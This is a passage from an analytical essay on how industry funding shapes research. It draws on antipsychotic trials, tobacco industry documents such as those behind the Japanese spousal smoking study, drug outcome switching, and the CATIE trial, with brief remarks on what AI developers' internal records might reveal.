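- **Titration.** Doctors have to raise the dose of some drugs gradually, including risperidone and clozapine, but not of olanzapine. In a short trial the slower drug has less time to work.
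- **Entry criteria.** Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were tried against it. Some patients might already have taken it without success, which would make it look worse, and few reports stated whether the trial had excluded them.
- **Statistics.** Some trials aimed only to show that the sponsor's drug was not much worse than its rival. Two of them accepted a threshold of just over 60% of the rival's effect.
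- **Wording.** Authors often described favorable results in detail and gave unfavorable ones a short sentence at the end, or left them out.

The people who compiled this list knew who had sponsored each trial, so their expectations could have influenced what they noticed. Heres and colleagues call the analysis speculative and most of the problems subtle. They suggest resolving the argument over doses by asking the competitor to propose the dose range for its own drug.

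### Why abstracts can lean further than the data

Even with different doses, the two companies' trials found few differences between olanzapine and risperidone. The letter *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy*, a response to Heres's paper, points out that the drugs did not differ on 21 of 25 efficacy measures in Lilly's trial. In Janssen's trial they did not differ on 33 of 37, including the main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. In both abstracts, the authors emphasized the greater efficacy of the sponsor's drug.

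A trial with many measures makes it easy to find a result that favors the sponsor's drug. Suppose two drugs are equally good and researchers compare them on 37 independent measures at the usual 5% level. The chance that at least one measure will significantly favor the sponsor's drug is 1 − 0.975³⁷, or about 61%. The true chance is lower because real measures overlap. A patient who hallucinates less, for example, will usually score better on several of them. But authors who can choose what to put in the abstract will often have something good to report about either drug.

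Reviewers who pool trials can prevent this by choosing the outcome before they look at the results. Leucht and colleagues (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, chose theirs in advance when they pooled 78 blinded trials with 13,558 patients. The work came from the same research group as Heres's paper. They used the change in total score on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a standard measure of schizophrenia symptoms. Olanzapine beat risperidone by 1.9 points. Drugs of this class beat placebo by about 10 points on average, and Leucht's team doubted that a difference of 1.9 matters to patients.

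They found little sign that sponsorship had changed the scores. Its effect was significant only for clozapine against risperidone, where it was 6.3 points in the expected direction. Leaving out company-sponsored trials did not change the results. In two trials sponsored by the maker of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, patients on that drug did 5 points worse than patients on olanzapine. Davis, Chen and Glick (2008), in *Issues that May Determine the Outcome of Antipsychotic Trials*, also found no effect of sponsorship on measured efficacy in 124 trials of newer drugs against older ones. That finding carries less weight because companies had apparently supported almost all of those trials, leaving few independent ones for comparison.

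Selective emphasis in the abstracts is probably a large part of why the sponsor's drug won 90% of the time. If unfair doses and entry criteria had decided most of these trials, the pooled scores should differ by sponsor, and they mostly don't. Bero and colleagues' review of 192 statin trials supports this. The Pink Sheet's *Antipsychotic Trials Biased Towards Sponsor's Drug, Study Suggests* reports that industry-sponsored trials in that review were 20 times more likely to have results favoring the sponsor's drug and 35 times more likely to have conclusions favoring it. These are presumably odds ratios, not risk ratios.

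But the pooled data do not show that the trials themselves were unbiased. Leucht's team warned that their test for sponsorship had little statistical power, because it compares whole studies rather than patients. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect in measured efficacy, though her data also included antidepressants and trials against placebo. Leucht's team left out 230 unblinded trials, partly because they had previously found that such trials favored the sponsor. A comparison by sponsor also misses any flaw that the trials share, such as the low doses of clozapine in most of them. Leucht's team think those doses are the most likely reason that clozapine did not outperform most of the drugs it was compared with.

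*Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs* (Leucht, Siafis and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the group, gives a more precise figure. In blinded company-sponsored trials, the sponsor's drug had no average advantage in overall symptoms (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.04). It did slightly better on negative symptoms, such as social withdrawal, and patients taking it needed medicine for movement side effects less often. It is hard to see how sponsors' drugs could average no advantage on the main outcome yet come out ahead in 90% of abstracts unless authors emphasized whatever their drug did well. But the zero average doesn't prove that the scores are unbiased, because a drug that is really worse than its rivals would need some bias in its favor to match them.

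### Working out what a funder wants

The funders' interests are much less obvious with tobacco harm reduction. This means replacing cigarettes with products that may be safer, such as e-cigarettes or snus, a moist tobacco that people put under the lip. A cigarette company might fear these products because they draw smokers away from cigarettes, or welcome them because it also sells them. A drug company that makes nicotine patches might see e-cigarettes as competition, or gain if doctors came to accept long-term nicotine use.

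In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction* (2019), Hendlin, Vora and colleagues collected 826 articles on the subject that peer-reviewed journals published between 1992 and 2016. They first listed 29 common arguments for and against harm reduction. Two investigators then scored each article on a five-point scale, from strongly in favor to strongly opposed, according to the arguments it contained and how firmly it took a position. A third investigator helped settle disagreements. For the analysis, they reduced the five points to three categories.

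| Declared funding or affiliation | In favor | Neutral or mixed | Opposed | Published odds ratio | Risk ratio for "in favor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-cigarette industry | 93.0% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 20.9 | 2.3 |
| Tobacco industry | 91.5% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 59.4 | 2.2 |
| Drug industry | 71.0% | 6.5% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| No industry | 41.1% | 10.4% | 48.6% | | |

The risk ratios are calculated from the shares in the table and are not adjusted for articles funded by more than one industry. The odds ratio for tobacco is nearly three times the one for e-cigarettes, although the shares in favor are almost the same. Only one of the 59 tobacco-funded articles opposed harm reduction, so the tobacco odds ratio is very unstable, and its interval has no upper limit.

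The drug-industry figures show why a researcher should write down each funder's expected interest before seeing the results. Hendlin and colleagues assume that all three industries have a financial interest in people switching products, and drug-company funding was associated with support for switching, though less strongly. Someone who reasoned from the market for nicotine patches would have predicted the opposite. If no prediction is recorded, a critic could call either result funding bias, saying the companies were promoting nicotine or protecting their patches. The same uncertainty applies to AI safety papers, because an AI developer might gain from either alarming or reassuring findings.

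Other explanations don't involve the drug companies' interests. Doctors who treat smokers may be more likely than other authors to have ties to the makers of stop-smoking medicines, and they may favor anything that gets their patients off cigarettes. Country could matter too, since 65% of articles from the United Kingdom supported harm reduction, compared with 35% from the United States. The published models include funding but not country.

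Articles without industry money may also have had funders with a preference. Public agencies and health charities often take positions on tobacco, and Hendlin's team worked at a university center for tobacco control with money from the US National Cancer Institute. The team suggests that industry-funded articles may have skewed the debate in favor of switching products. That may well be right, but there was no settled answer to judge the two groups of articles against, as there was for passive smoking. A complete coding would record which answer each funder preferred, including public funders.

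Masking was weaker than in the antipsychotic study. An assistant who had not seen the articles' content recorded the funding, but Hendlin and colleagues acknowledge that the people who scored the articles might have known about the authors' conflicts of interest. Most of the articles were letters, commentaries and other opinion pieces, which take more judgment to score than a trial abstract, so a rater's expectations could bias the scores more.

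### Neutral and multi-part conclusions

Hendlin and colleagues left the 77 neutral or mixed articles out of their main analysis, then checked the results with those articles counted as not in favor. This choice can greatly change an odds ratio. In the raw counts for tobacco funding, the odds ratio is about 64 without the neutral articles and about 15 with them, although only four of the tobacco-funded articles were neutral. The risk ratio is between 2.1 and 2.2 either way. Keeping a neutral category and reporting the share of articles in each category avoids this problem and, unlike the six-point scale, doesn't force raters to pick a side.

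A neutral conclusion can also be what a funder wants. A company that designs a trial to show that its drug is not much worse than a popular rival would be satisfied with a neutral conclusion. If coders count that conclusion as a failure to favor the sponsor, they will underestimate how often sponsors get the conclusions they want. The record of each funder's interest should therefore include whether a neutral conclusion would suit it.

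Many conclusions have several parts, which can favor different drugs. In the first eight weeks of Janssen's trial, patients on risperidone gained less weight and had less dry mouth, while those on olanzapine had less insomnia and fewer headaches. Leucht, Kissling and Davis (2009) argue in *Second-generation antipsychotics for schizophrenia* that experts read the same data on these drugs differently because some care most about cost and others about efficacy, weight gain or movement side effects. They think values drive the debate more than data do. Two abstracts that favor different drugs could therefore both be accurate.

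A single score for the whole conclusion can't separate that kind of disagreement from bias. Raters could instead score efficacy, side effects and cost separately, and record which the authors put first. If Lilly's abstracts lead with symptoms and Janssen's with weight gain, that difference in emphasis is a finding even if every sentence is true.

### Interests that change over time

A company's interest in an answer can weaken or reverse over time. Risperidone was the new drug in the early 1990s, but a few years later it was the established one that newer drugs had to beat. By 2009 it had lost patent protection, according to Leucht and colleagues. Once other companies can sell cheap copies, the original maker earns much less from a favorable trial. If it has a successor to sell, it may prefer that the old drug lose.

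The articles on tobacco harm reduction cover 24 years, and two thirds of them appeared after 2010. A cigarette company that began selling e-cigarettes during those 24 years could have wanted opposite answers before and after, and a single code for "tobacco industry" would hide that change.

Coders should therefore assign each funder an interest for a stated period. They should use the interest the funder had when it agreed to pay, since that is when it could choose the researchers and influence the design. A trial can take years to reach print, so coders who have only the publication date will have to estimate the date of the agreement, and they should also do that before reading the conclusion.

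## Internal documents as evidence of hidden sponsor influence

Hendlin's team had to infer what cigarette and drug companies wanted, and Barnes and Bero could count only the industry ties they knew about. Internal memos can show both the motives and the ties, because executives sometimes wrote down which result they hoped for, whom they were paying and how they planned to keep it secret. Companies rarely release such memos by choice. Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, found 361 health studies that relied on internal company documents. The documents came from lawsuits in 97% of the studies and from tobacco companies in 90%.

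### How lawsuits open a company's files

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Most of the documents exchanged stay out of public view. Judges often let a company mark documents as confidential, and attorney-client privilege lets it withhold communications in which it sought legal advice. A document usually becomes public because a lawyer uses it in open court, a judge unseals it, or the company agrees to release it in a settlement.

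The state of Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the cigarette companies. In 1995 the court ordered every party to put its documents in a shared depository, according to *Role of Confidential Industry Documents* (1999). The companies eventually handed over more than 30 million pages, according to *State of Minnesota & Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota*, a summary by Ciresi Conlin, the law firm of the plaintiffs' lead lawyers.

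The hardest fight was over documents that the companies called privileged. Their lawyers had supervised scientific research, so the companies could claim that papers about the research were legal papers. Arguing for the plaintiffs' side, Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton write in *Decades of Deceit* that privilege covers legal advice but not scientific information merely passed to a lawyer. In March 1998 a state appeals court found that the companies had shown no good reason to keep nearly 40,000 documents secret (Stawicki 1998, *Court rules tobacco documents be released*). The US Supreme Court refused to halt the release. Within days, according to McCallum (1998) in *STATE'S CASE...more secret docs presented in court*, the plaintiffs' lawyer was reading out memos indicating that industry lawyers had directed the companies' health research.

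The case settled that May, just before the jury began to deliberate. That settlement and a national one with 46 states later that year required the companies to make their documents public. The two settlements led to the release of about 70 million pages, according to Hurt, Ebbert and colleagues (2009) in *Open Doorway to Truth*. Many are now in the UCSF Industry Documents Library, a free online archive that the University of California, San Francisco, set up in 2002. The library has since added documents from the opioid, drug, chemical, food and fossil fuel industries. It holds over 26 million documents, according to Tasker in *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*.

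### Searching millions of pages

To reconstruct a single project, researchers use snowball searching. They start with broad terms, read the results, and then search for the names, project titles and file locations they find. A random sample is of little use here because if 50 relevant documents lie among several million, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of them.

Researchers also use Bates numbers, the serial numbers that lawyers stamp on each page during discovery. Pages that were filed together usually have neighboring numbers, so a researcher who finds one useful memo can look up the pages on either side of it. This turns up documents that a keyword search would miss, such as a handwritten note or a fax with a vague title.

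The method depends heavily on the searcher's judgment. Two researchers who follow different leads can find different files, and neither can know what they missed. Researchers therefore check what they find against published papers, court testimony, news reports and, if possible, the people involved. The case below shows how much checking with the people involved can change the conclusions.

### The industry's answer to Hirayama

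In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that nonsmoking Japanese women married to heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of those married to nonsmokers. Ong and Glantz note in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time* that he is generally credited with publishing the first evidence linking passive smoking to lung cancer. Two similar studies appeared at about the same time, and the result of one was not statistically significant.

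There was a serious objection to Hirayama's finding. Some women who say they don't smoke do, and smokers tend to marry smokers, so more of these hidden smokers will be among the wives of smokers. Suppose that passive smoking is harmless, that smoking makes a woman ten times as likely to get lung cancer, and that 6% of supposedly nonsmoking wives of smokers secretly smoke, compared with 2% of the wives of nonsmokers. The ratio of the two groups' risks would then be

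(0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 10) ÷ (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10) = 1.54 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.3

Hidden smoking alone would then produce a 30% increase in risk. For the risk to double, about 15% of the smokers' wives would have to be hidden smokers. These percentages are invented, and in 1991 nobody had good figures for Japan.

Hong and Bero (2002), in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, used the archives to trace how cigarette companies planned a study to counter Hirayama's. They searched for phrases such as "Japanese Spousal Study", consultants' names and neighboring Bates numbers. They found 327 documents, 48 of which discussed these plans.

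In April 1991 Robert Pages, a scientist at Philip Morris, wrote to a senior vice president about the proposed study. He thought there was a very good chance it would show that Japanese women were exposed to about as much smoke as Western women, contrary to what Hirayama's defenders had claimed. He wrote that the work should look like a Japanese study, with two Japanese scientists as principal investigators. Christopher Proctor, whom Hong and Bero describe as chief scientist of British American Tobacco, would be a "behind-the-scenes" director whose name should not appear on any publication.

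Pages also raised the possibility of naming the Center for Indoor Air Research, which the tobacco companies funded, as the study's sponsor to "hide" the industry's involvement. A colleague, Thomas Osdene, suggested the next day that they might use the center as a "cover". In the end, Philip Morris paid for the study with help from five other companies.

Covington and Burling, a law firm that represented the industry, managed the project for $30,000. Industry officials had edited an August 1991 version of the proposal, which was marked as confidential attorney work product, a label that protected it from disclosure. In that version, one of the Japanese scientists, Jun Kagawa, would do the writing, and the other, Eiji Yano, would collect and analyze the data. Peter Lee, the statistician who had debated Peto and Doll in 1986, would get $5,000 to review the design and help interpret the data,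 but he was not expected to be a co-author.

Hong and Bero found seven dated drafts of the resulting paper. The first listed only the two Japanese scientists as authors, the second added Lee, and the rest listed Lee alone. In July 1993 Proctor wrote to tobacco executives recommending that Lee submit the paper. It appeared in 1995 in the *International Archives of Occupational and Environmental Health*, with Lee as sole author. Lee concluded that studies like Hirayama's had "little scientific basis" because so many Japanese women misreported their smoking. He thanked Yano and acknowledged money from "several companies of the tobacco industry", but did not mention Proctor or the law firm.

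### What the documents left out

Hong and Bero could not find out why the authorship had changed. Yano learned from their article that Lee had published the paper, and he explained the change in 2005 in *Japanese spousal smoking study revisited*. He writes that he knew the industry was paying and that Proctor had assured him the results would be respected. He received a draft in October 1992 and disputed how it treated the data. In July 1993 he wrote that they had "fundamental issues" to discuss. Less than three weeks later, Proctor asked the companies to approve the change of author.

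In November 1994 a scientist named Franz Adlkofer told Yano that the journal's editor had asked him to review Lee's manuscript. Yano explained his objections, assumed the paper would not appear, and only later learned that Adlkofer worked for the German cigarette industry's trade association.

Hong and Bero had inferred from a grant proposal that Yano and Kagawa originated the study, but Yano says that Proctor, whom he describes as an employee of the law firm at the time, invited him to join. Lee, who had strong reason to dispute Yano's account, agrees that Proctor drafted the protocol. Yano also received a draft of the paper in October 1992 that named him as sole author, and it matches none of the seven drafts that Hong and Bero describe. So even a careful search of the archives missed part of the paper's history and got the study's origin wrong.

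Yano reports that Japanese anti-smoking campaigners, relying on misleading translations of Hong and Bero's article, accused him of attacking Hirayama and demanded that his medical school censor his research.

### Was the study wrong?

The industry's role was hidden, but Lee's conclusion could still be correct. Yano and Lee argued about this in print, and their disagreement centers on a single table. The researchers had asked 396 women whether they smoked and tested their urine for cotinine. They measured cotinine relative to creatinine to adjust for how dilute the urine was. More than 100 nanograms of cotinine per milligram of creatinine usually indicates a smoker.

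| | Test indicates a smoker | Test indicates a nonsmoker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said she smoked | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Said she did not | 28 | 290 | 318 |

Yano notes that the test contradicted 8 of the 78 women who said they smoked (10.3%) and 28 of the 318 who said they did not (8.8%). He suspects that the test was unreliable, because a Japanese woman might hide that she smokes but has no reason to claim falsely that she does. He adds that the test results did not correlate with readings from the nicotine monitors that 100 nonsmoking women wore for a week, while the women's own reports of exposure did.

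In *Japanese spousal study*, Lee compares the women's answers with a cotinine test, which he trusts more. Of the 98 women whom the test identified as smokers, 28 (29%) said they did not smoke. Lee argues that the test could distinguish smokers from nonsmokers, even if it measured passive exposure poorly, because cotinine levels were almost 100 times as high in admitted smokers as in the others. He adds that two other studies of Asian women had found high rates of misreporting.

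Lee's statistical argument seems stronger. Yano claims that random errors would have made Hirayama's result too small. That is generally true of errors about the husband's smoking, but errors about the wife's own smoking can push the result up, as the example above shows. A test that fails to detect passive smoke may still detect active smoking. But Lee's argument requires all or most of the 28 women to be real smokers, and the table cannot establish that. If the test wrongly flagged 9% of nonsmokers, about 28 women would appear to be hidden smokers even if every woman had told the truth. Retesting those 28 women with another method would have helped.

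Hong and Bero's summary of this result also appears to be wrong. They write that 22 of 106 women who claimed never to have smoked were misclassified, but according to Yano, 286 women made that claim. The 106 is probably the total number of smokers, the 78 who admitted smoking plus the 28 the test identified.

Yano's stronger complaint is about what the paper omitted. The study was also meant to check whether smokers' families had worse diets and habits that could explain the extra cancers. Among nonsmoking wives, those exposed to smoke differed significantly from the others on only 3 of 54 items, about as many as chance alone would produce. This result went against another of the industry's explanations for Hirayama's finding. Lee replies that he cut the table of these results to simplify the paper after a journal rejected it, and that his discussion section still cited some of them. He also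 says the table showed a generally poorer lifestyle among smokers' wives, though the difference was not significant. He says he never saw the data from the monitors and never intended to report everything.

The companies said in their defense that they had disclosed the funding, and a tobacco company spokesman told HealthDay that the paper clearly stated it had industry support. It did, so readers in 1995 were warned about the funding, but they could not have known that a lawyer's employee had directed the study or that the scientist who ran the fieldwork disagreed with its conclusion. *Research from tobacco industry affiliated authors* (Chapman, 2005) calls the episode a flagrant case of attempted ghost authorship, in which someone other than the named author does the writing. Proctor was offered a chance to respond but did not comment.

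### Lawyers and the choice of projects

A critic could dismiss the Japanese study as an exception because it was a single project. Records of the industry's research funds are more useful here because they cover many projects.

The cigarette companies set up the Council for Tobacco Research in 1954 (under another name) and claimed it would fund independent science. According to Bero, its scientific advisory board reviewed some grants, but from 1966 industry lawyers made many funding decisions directly. Between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects". In a 1978 memo, the top lawyer at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote that one purpose of such projects was to find scientists who might testify for the industry. Law firms also funded studies of other possible causes of disease, such as genes, stress and low-protein diets.

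Philip Morris and two other companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. It too had separate routes to funding, with a board of scientists reviewing one group of projects and a board of tobacco executives reviewing the other. The figures below cover 1989 to 1993.

| Who reviewed the project | Total awarded | Share of projects about secondhand smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | $11.2 million | At most 30% |
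| Tobacco executives | $4.0 million | Almost two thirds |

The executives kept about a quarter of the money for projects they chose themselves, and those projects were far more likely than the others to be about tobacco smoke. Most measured how much smoke people were exposed to rather than whether it made them ill, which suited the industry's argument that exposures were too low to matter. Six scientists funded by the center testified at government hearings, and all supported the industry's position.

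This resembles the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner modeled, but here the companies' records show who did the selecting. The scientists who received peer-reviewed grants could have done honest work on mold or cooking fumes. Bero thinks the industry used these grants to gain credibility and draw attention away from smoke. The records are consistent with that, though a center for indoor air research had legitimate reasons to study other pollutants.

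In some cases influence went beyond the choice of question. Bero reports that a congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in a study the center had funded, which had concluded that good ventilation could keep the air clean despite moderate smoking. Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006; this is Richard Barnes, not the Deborah Barnes who worked with Bero) examined another of the center's projects in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*. The industry cited that project to argue that people inhale less smoke at work than at home. They argue that the project reached this result by mixing workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not. The study's author, Roger Jenkins, replied. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) answered in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* that he had not disputed their central finding, that the cigarette company RJ Reynolds had originated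 the study and had substantial control over it throughout.

The center closed under the 1998 settlement. In 2000 Philip Morris started a similar program, and three of its six advisory board members had been affiliated with the center.

### Changed outcomes in drug trials

Researchers have used drug companies' documents far less. Wieland's team found only 20 such studies up to 2011, and *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents* (Gagnon and Dong, 2023) found 37 papers. But these documents often include a trial's protocol, the plan written before the trial starts. A researcher can compare the protocol with the published article line by line, which requires much less interpretation than reading a memo.

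Vedula, Bero and colleagues used internal company documents to study trial reporting in *Outcome Reporting in Industry-Sponsored Trials of Gabapentin for Off-Label Use* (2009). Gabapentin, which Pfizer sells as Neurontin, is an epilepsy drug that its makers also promoted for conditions regulators had not approved it to treat, such as bipolar disorder and migraine. Lawsuits over that marketing produced internal documents for 20 trials, 12 of which had been published.

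In 8 of the 12 published trials, the primary outcome, the main measure by which a trial succeeds or fails, differed from the one in the protocol. The 12 protocols listed 21 primary outcomes. The articles omitted six of these and reported four as secondary outcomes. The articles reported 28 primary outcomes, 12 of which were new. When a trial found no significant benefit on its planned primary outcome, the company either did not publish it in full or published it with a different primary outcome.

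Researchers sometimes change an outcome for good reasons, such as an impractical measure, but those reasons should not depend on whether the result was significant. Wieland and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the gabapentin study, also cite internal memos that describe such changes as part of a "publication strategy".

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents for the company that became GlaxoSmithKline. Keller and colleagues (2001) reported that the drug was effective. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, used documents from litigation to show that paroxetine had not beaten placebo on any of the eight outcomes in the original protocol. The researchers had tested at least 19 other outcomes, and paroxetine did better than placebo on four of the 27. In a 1998 internal paper, the company's staff wrote that it would be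 "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trial had not shown efficacy.

An embarrassing memo can make an honest result look suspicious, so independent reanalysis of the data matters. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) found in *Restoring Study 329* that depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, with no significant difference between the groups. They also found more suicidal thoughts and behavior on paroxetine than the original article had reported. Keller and several co-authors argued that the charge of misreporting was wrong by both the standards of the time and current ones, and that critics were judging them with hindsight. Their argument may excuse some of the article's description of side effects, but it is a weaker defense of the efficacy claim, because the protocol had already stated how the researchers would judge success.

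Outsiders could show both that the company behind Study 329 wanted to avoid a negative conclusion and that the data supported one. The Japanese spousal study is a weaker case because there is strong evidence of concealment without strong evidence that the result was wrong.

### Where documents mislead

A shocking memo doesn't show how common the behavior was. Hong and Bero's 48 documents concern one study, so they can't show whether the industry concealed its role in 5% or 95% of the research it paid for. The gabapentin study is more informative because it begins with a list of trials and counts how many changed. The records of the Center for Indoor Air Research allow the same kind of count. Researchers who want to measure how common influence is need such a list before they read memos.

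Memos also record ideas that nobody carried out. Two Philip Morris scientists suggested using the center to conceal the funding of the Japanese study, but the companies paid for it directly and the published paper acknowledged them. A reader who found only those two memos would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the funding, though not about Proctor.

Lawyers influence what the archives contain. Plaintiffs request documents that might help them win, and defendants fight hardest over the ones that would hurt them. A trial exhibit may be one memo out of thousands, chosen because it would sound bad to a jury. The bulk releases of tobacco papers reduce this problem because they include routine files. Drug researchers usually work with smaller sets. Some of them have also worked for plaintiffs, including Dickersin in the gabapentin litigation and Jureidini on Study 329. That work could have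 affected which trials they chose to examine, but anyone can check their counts by comparing the protocols with the articles.

Missing documents are harder to allow for. Chapman writes that the tobacco industry shredded papers it expected to be embarrassing. In 1986 a Brown & Williamson lawyer advised that sister companies abroad should stop producing information helpful to plaintiffs. People also avoid writing things down, and some of the argument between Yano and Proctor took place by phone. Not finding a damaging memo is therefore poor evidence that a company behaved well.

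Documents also come almost entirely from organizations that someone has sued. Muggli, Lee and colleagues (2008) could study British American Tobacco's activities in China for *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China* because litigation against the major cigarette manufacturers had made the company's internal papers public. Public health groups and charities have seldom had to open their files. Bero expects companies to dominate the examples partly for this reason and partly because they have more money to spend on influencing research. Nobody can check how much each explanation contributes without seeing the internal documents of those groups and charities. Yano's account suggests that campaigners put pressure on scientists too, though he is describing his own dispute.

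### Documents from technology companies

The UCSF library lists no collection from technology companies, so nobody can search their internal research the way Hong and Bero searched tobacco files. Most of the internal research that has become public came out through leaks and individual lawsuits.

The closest parallel to the tobacco documents comes from a lawsuit that US school districts have brought against Meta and other social media companies over harm to young people. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, a Reuters article from November 2025, reports on a filing in that case. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Meta and the survey company Nielsen ran a 2020 project, code-named Mercury, that studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week, and these people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The lawyers allege that Meta then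 ended the work without publishing it, and that one employee compared keeping quiet to what tobacco companies had done.

These are allegations in a document written to win a case. The underlying records were not public when Reuters reported on the filing, so outsiders could not check whether the quotations were fair. Meta's spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. That is plausible, since participants in such a study know they have given up Facebook, and those who have heard it is bad for them may report feeling better. But a company can still publish a flawed study and explain its flaws. Meta's explanation would be less convincing if it had published studies with similar flaws when they showed benefits. Bak-Coleman and colleagues made this kind of comparison within Meta's published work and found a looser statistical standard for benefits than for possible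 harms.

Lawsuits against AI developers may not reveal anything about safety research, because the documents that courts require depend on the legal claims. The emails that became public in 2024 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI mostly concern who would fund and control the company, because that was the dispute. Memos about a safety study are more likely to come out if plaintiffs claim that a developer knew its product was dangerous and hid the evidence, as plaintiffs claimed in lawsuits against tobacco companies.

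Even then, the public would see little unless a settlement or court order required it. State governments have recently obtained such terms. The e-cigarette company Juul settled with six states and the District of Columbia in 2023, and that settlement opened more than two million internal documents to the public, according to Tasker. A separate settlement with North Carolina opened nearly three million. A similar term in a settlement with an AI developer could show which safety studies the developer had funded, changed or withheld. But the tobacco papers took decades to emerge, and by then most of the studies they describe had already served their purpose.

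## Public trials that retested industry-favored treatments

Internal documents can show that a company hid its part in a study, as with the Japanese spousal study, but they often can't show whether the study's result was wrong. When the dispute is about a treatment, a funder with no product to sell can pay for a new trial that compares the rival treatments directly. Its investigators can choose their own doses and comparator, and an outcome that matters to patients.

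Barnes and Bero, Heres and Oostrom all compared studies, which shows that findings are correlated with funding but doesn't settle why. A new trial randomly assigns patients to treatments, so it tests the disputed claim directly. If a company says its drug is better than an older one and a large, fair trial finds no difference, that is good evidence against the claim, whatever produced the earlier results. But the trial only compares drugs, so we can't use it to estimate how often funding skews research.

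Three large public trials retested industry-favored treatments. CATIE and CUtLASS compared older and newer drugs for schizophrenia, and ALLHAT compared drugs for high blood pressure.

### CATIE: four newer antipsychotics and an old one

In the early 2000s, second-generation antipsychotics had about 90% of the US market. Industry-sponsored trials had consistently found them more effective than the older, first-generation drugs, according to NEJM Clinician, but company trials comparing the newer drugs with each other had produced contradictory results. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) funded the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE). NIMH said companies had run most of the earlier trials to get their drugs approved. Those trials usually lasted only four to eight weeks and enrolled a narrow range of patients.

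*Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia* (Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues, 2005) reported a trial of 1,493 patients at 57 US sites. The investigators randomly assigned patients to olanzapine, quetiapine, risperidone, ziprasidone or the older drug perphenazine, and followed them for up to 18 months. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. The primary outcome was how long patients took the drug before stopping for any reason, which combines the patient's and the doctor's judgments of whether the benefits are worth the side effects.

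| Drug | Stopped within 18 months | Median months before stopping | Stopped because it didn't work well enough | Stopped because of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 64% | 9.2 | 15% | 19% |
| Risperidone | 74% | 4.8 | 27% | 10% |
| Perphenazine (older) | 75% | 5.6 | 25% | 16% |
| Ziprasidone | 79% | 3.5 | 24% | 15% |
| Quetiapine | 82% | 4.6 | 28% | 15% |

Lieberman's team found that patients stayed on olanzapine longest. Patients stopped taking it at 0.63 times the rate for quetiapine and 0.75 times the rate for risperidone (hazard ratios), and both differences were statistically significant. Olanzapine also had the worst effect on weight, with 30% of patients gaining at least 7% of their body weight, compared with 7% to 16% of patients in the other groups.

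Perphenazine did about as well as the other three newer drugs. The hazard ratio for risperidone against perphenazine was 1.00, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.23. The drugs did not differ significantly on rating scales of movement side effects such as stiffness and tremor, which were supposed to be the main drawback of the older drugs. However, 8% of patients stopped taking perphenazine because of such effects, compared with 2% to 4% for the newer drugs.

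CATIE therefore undermined the claim that the newer drugs are better as a class, but it did not overturn Eli Lilly's claims for olanzapine. On the main outcome, it supported Lilly's ranking of olanzapine above risperidone and went against Janssen's opposite ranking.

The trial's evidence on whether olanzapine beat perphenazine is less clear than the usual summary suggests. The hazard ratio was 0.78, close to the significant 0.75 against risperidone, and its confidence interval (0.63 to 0.96) excludes 1. But because Lieberman's team compared perphenazine with three drugs, they required a p-value of 0.017 or less instead of 0.05, and they got 0.021. The correction was proper, but the difference they reported as not significant probably exists, and they call it moderate.

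### The case against CATIE

Critics mainly object to the doses. The letter *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy* argues that the doses of quetiapine, ziprasidone and risperidone were too low, which made olanzapine look better. Leucht and colleagues make a similar point about risperidone. Its average dose was 3.9 mg a day, and many patients got 3 mg or less, which dose studies had found less effective.

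Ordinary prescribing patterns give this complaint some support. Doctors in the United States then prescribed an average of 14 mg of olanzapine a day for schizophrenia, while CATIE's patients averaged 20.1 mg, about 44% more. For risperidone, the averages were almost identical (3.8 and 3.9 mg). But quetiapine's dose was also 40% above ordinary practice, and more patients stopped taking it than any other drug, so higher doses can't be the whole explanation.

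The companies donated the drugs, and each advised on the dose of its own product. Lieberman's team report that the companies had no other part in the design, analysis or interpretation. Heres and colleagues later proposed much the same arrangement. It prevents a company from choosing a bad dose for a competitor's drug, but the dose used may still be wrong.

The letter's second objection is that some patients were assigned a drug they were already taking. Of the olanzapine patients, 51% did not have to give up a previous antipsychotic, compared with 45% for risperidone, 35% for quetiapine and 30% for ziprasidone. Changing drugs is risky for a stable patient, so this would favor olanzapine. The letter adds that the CATIE paper's analysis ignored the problem, which is not quite right, because Lieberman's team adjusted for the drug each patient had taken before the trial and the comparisons were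 much the same. Essock and colleagues later found that patients assigned to the drug they were already taking did stay on it longer, but that the original pattern remained when those patients were excluded.

This objection also can't explain why perphenazine did so well. Few patients could have been taking it before the trial, so almost everyone assigned to it who was already on an antipsychotic had to switch drugs.

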